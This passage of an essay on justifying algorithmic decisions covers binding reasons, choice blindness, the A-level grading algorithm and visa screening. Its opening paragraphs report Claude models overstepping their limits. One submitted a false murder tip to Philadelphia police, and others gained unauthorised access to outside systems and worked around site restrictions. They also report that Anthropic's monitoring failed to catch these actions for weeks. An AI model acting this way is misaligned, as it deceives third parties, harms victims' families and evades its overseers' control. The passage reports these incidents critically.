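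According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), a small Claude model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed it had never reached them.

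Anthropic responded mainly with preventive measures. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also began to change how it trains its models. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) also mentions a new blocker. Cutting off access works whatever caused the behaviour, so Anthropic didn't need a full explanation of the false tip before acting.

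The police raised different concerns, pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and saying that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. They also called the delay of nearly 12 weeks in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). To answer that objection, Anthropic would have to explain its monitoring rather than its model, including who was supposed to notice such actions and how soon it should have told the police.

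Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave fewer details for the same reason. Both reasons are sensible, but without this information most readers can't check the claim of minimal impact. The Philadelphia police could check it for their own case because they had a separate record, the kind of outside evidence that Brandes recommends.

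A company investigating itself can also overlook evidence, as an earlier inquiry shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, the company discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious.

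Preparing for an outside reader thus gave the engineers better information, which is a reason not to separate the two inquiries too strictly. Aviation avoids the problem because its safety investigators are outsiders who work for a public authority rather than the airline.

### Reasons that bind later decisions

Reviewers and engineers could rely on the same explanation if the organisation that gave it had to follow it afterwards. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that giving a reason already commits the giver in this way, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a bank refuses an applicant "because of a recent default", it implies that a recent default counts against other applicants too. The bank can still treat a later applicant differently, but it must then explain how that case differs.

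Schauer's argument also explains why some decision-makers don't give reasons. Someone who can't foresee later cases may not want to commit to a general reason. Juries, for example, give verdicts without reasons, and the US Supreme Court usually doesn't say why it declines to hear a case.

The definition of a sufficient explanation closely fits this idea. Under the rule "D and (H or S)", the bank refuses every applicant with a default and high debt, so it already keeps the commitment implied by giving that reason. If it gave only "recent default" as the reason, it would break the implied commitment, because it approves applicants with a default who have low debt and a long credit history. A reviewer can judge whether a binding reason justified the past refusal, and an engineer or a new applicant can use it to predict the next one.

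Peters argues that people often make their stated reasons true by acting on them. The evidence comes partly from experiments on "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Critics of human decision-making cite this to show that people's reasons are no more faithful than an AI system's. But when participants later chose between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the altered views lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

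Other people help to hold us to the reasons we give. A manager who rejects one candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced can expect complaints. Post hoc explanation systems lack this mechanism, because their explanations have no effect on the model they describe. In Peters's example about reoffending, the explanation that cites age stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. Peters worries that people will trust such explanations too much, because they assume that whoever gives a reason will try to act consistently with it.

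This evidence supports control better than justification. The participants' reasons helped to predict their later choices but were false about the first one. A loan officer who invents a reason for a refusal and then follows it in later decisions has not justified that refusal. Peters also infers that people's reasons are generally reliable because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency, but this is indirect evidence at best. Peters knows of no study that directly compares the predictive accuracy of human and AI explanations.

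A language model's stated reasons can affect the rest of its answer, but they normally don't affect the next applicant's case. GPT-5.2, for example, violated its own stated principle when researchers swapped the sexes of the people in the road. *Self-CTRL* proposes training models to act consistently with their explanations, which might reduce such failures. But a model isn't held accountable for breaking a commitment, so it is better to hold the operator to the commitment.

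A bank could hold itself to the reasons it gives by storing each one as a rule and testing new decisions against those rules. Suppose it tells several hundred applicants that it refused them because of a recent default, and the next month its system approves 60 applicants who also have one. The software would flag all 60 approvals for someone with the authority to act. That person might find that all 60 had low debt and a long credit history, which the refused applicants lacked, and correct the refusal letters to say so. If they found no relevant difference, either the system would need repair or the bank would owe some people a new decision.

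The law could provide the pressure that comes from other people's complaints in Peters's account. Under the *Chenery* rule, a US agency must defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. Brandes notes that the Supreme Court restated the rule in 2020, allowing an agency to elaborate on its original reasons but not to add new ones. The rule binds the agency in disputes about the past decision. Schauer's commitment covers future cases, so the bank would also need a duty to explain any departure from its earlier reasons.

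Binding reasons also have weaknesses. A bank can avoid committing itself by giving vague reasons, such as "overall credit profile". It can also be consistently wrong, as when the faulty loan system treated everyone with a missing file alike. And if the bank has to explain every departure from thousands of old letters each time it changes a model, it may put off a necessary repair. Letting the bank withdraw a reason publicly, with an explanation and a date, instead of answering for each letter separately would reduce that burden.

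### Public justification of the whole system

Binding reasons still start from individual decisions. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that governments should instead justify their systems as a whole to the public. Pamuk distinguishes five things that someone might justify:

- why an individual received a particular decision
- why the decision rule is acceptable
- why the system aims at the measure it does
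- how developers trained it to pursue that measure, and how well they succeeded
- how it affects different groups and the relations between them

Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model deal mainly with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three, because those involve political choices that people can understand and dispute without understanding the model.

Part of the argument is that individual explanations can increase the state's power over people. Suppose a child protection system tells parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or received mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Publishing technical details instead gives power to the experts who interpret them, and these experts often work for the companies that built the systems.

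Pamuk's most persuasive example is the algorithm that the UK government used to assign A-level grades, which decide university places, after it cancelled exams in 2020. The algorithm combined each school's past results with its ranking of its students. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A counterfactual explanation might have told students that a higher ranking would have raised their grades, but by then they could not use that advice. People learned more from the government's account of its aims, which were to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, because they could trace the pattern of losers back to those choices. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days, and two senior officials lost or left their posts.

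This served both purposes to some extent. The public judged a past decision about the system, and the government changed what happened next, without anyone explaining an individual grade. But it isn't clear how much the official justification contributed, since students knew their grades and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Pamuk also acknowledges that the algorithm did not use machine learning.

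The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children reported to the authorities in a Pennsylvania county, is a harder case. The county published much of its data and methodology and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool increases or reduces racial disparities. Pamuk blames the lack of a public forum in which officials defend their aims to the families most affected. Such a forum could help people decide which kinds of disparity are unacceptable, but determining the tool's actual effects would still require the technical work that Pamuk thinks gives experts too much power.

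Pamuk also discusses a March 2025 policy under which the US State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Reports of 1,400 visa revocations followed within about six weeks. Pamuk wants the government to explain how it defined such support, which examples it used to train the system, and how it weighed wrongful revocations against missed cases. Those answers would help the public decide whether to accept the policy. They would also help engineers, who can't sensibly adjust the system without knowing which errors matter more.

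Public justification would not be enough for a student whose visa the government revoked because the system misread a joke. Pamuk allows for court challenges alongside political accountability, and a court would need the student's post, the system's output and the official's reasons for acting on it. Public justification works best when the fault lies in a system's aims, as with the A-level grades, where the remedy could be the same for everyone. A public hearing on a bank's lending policy is very unlikely to reveal that a clerk mistyped one applicant's income.
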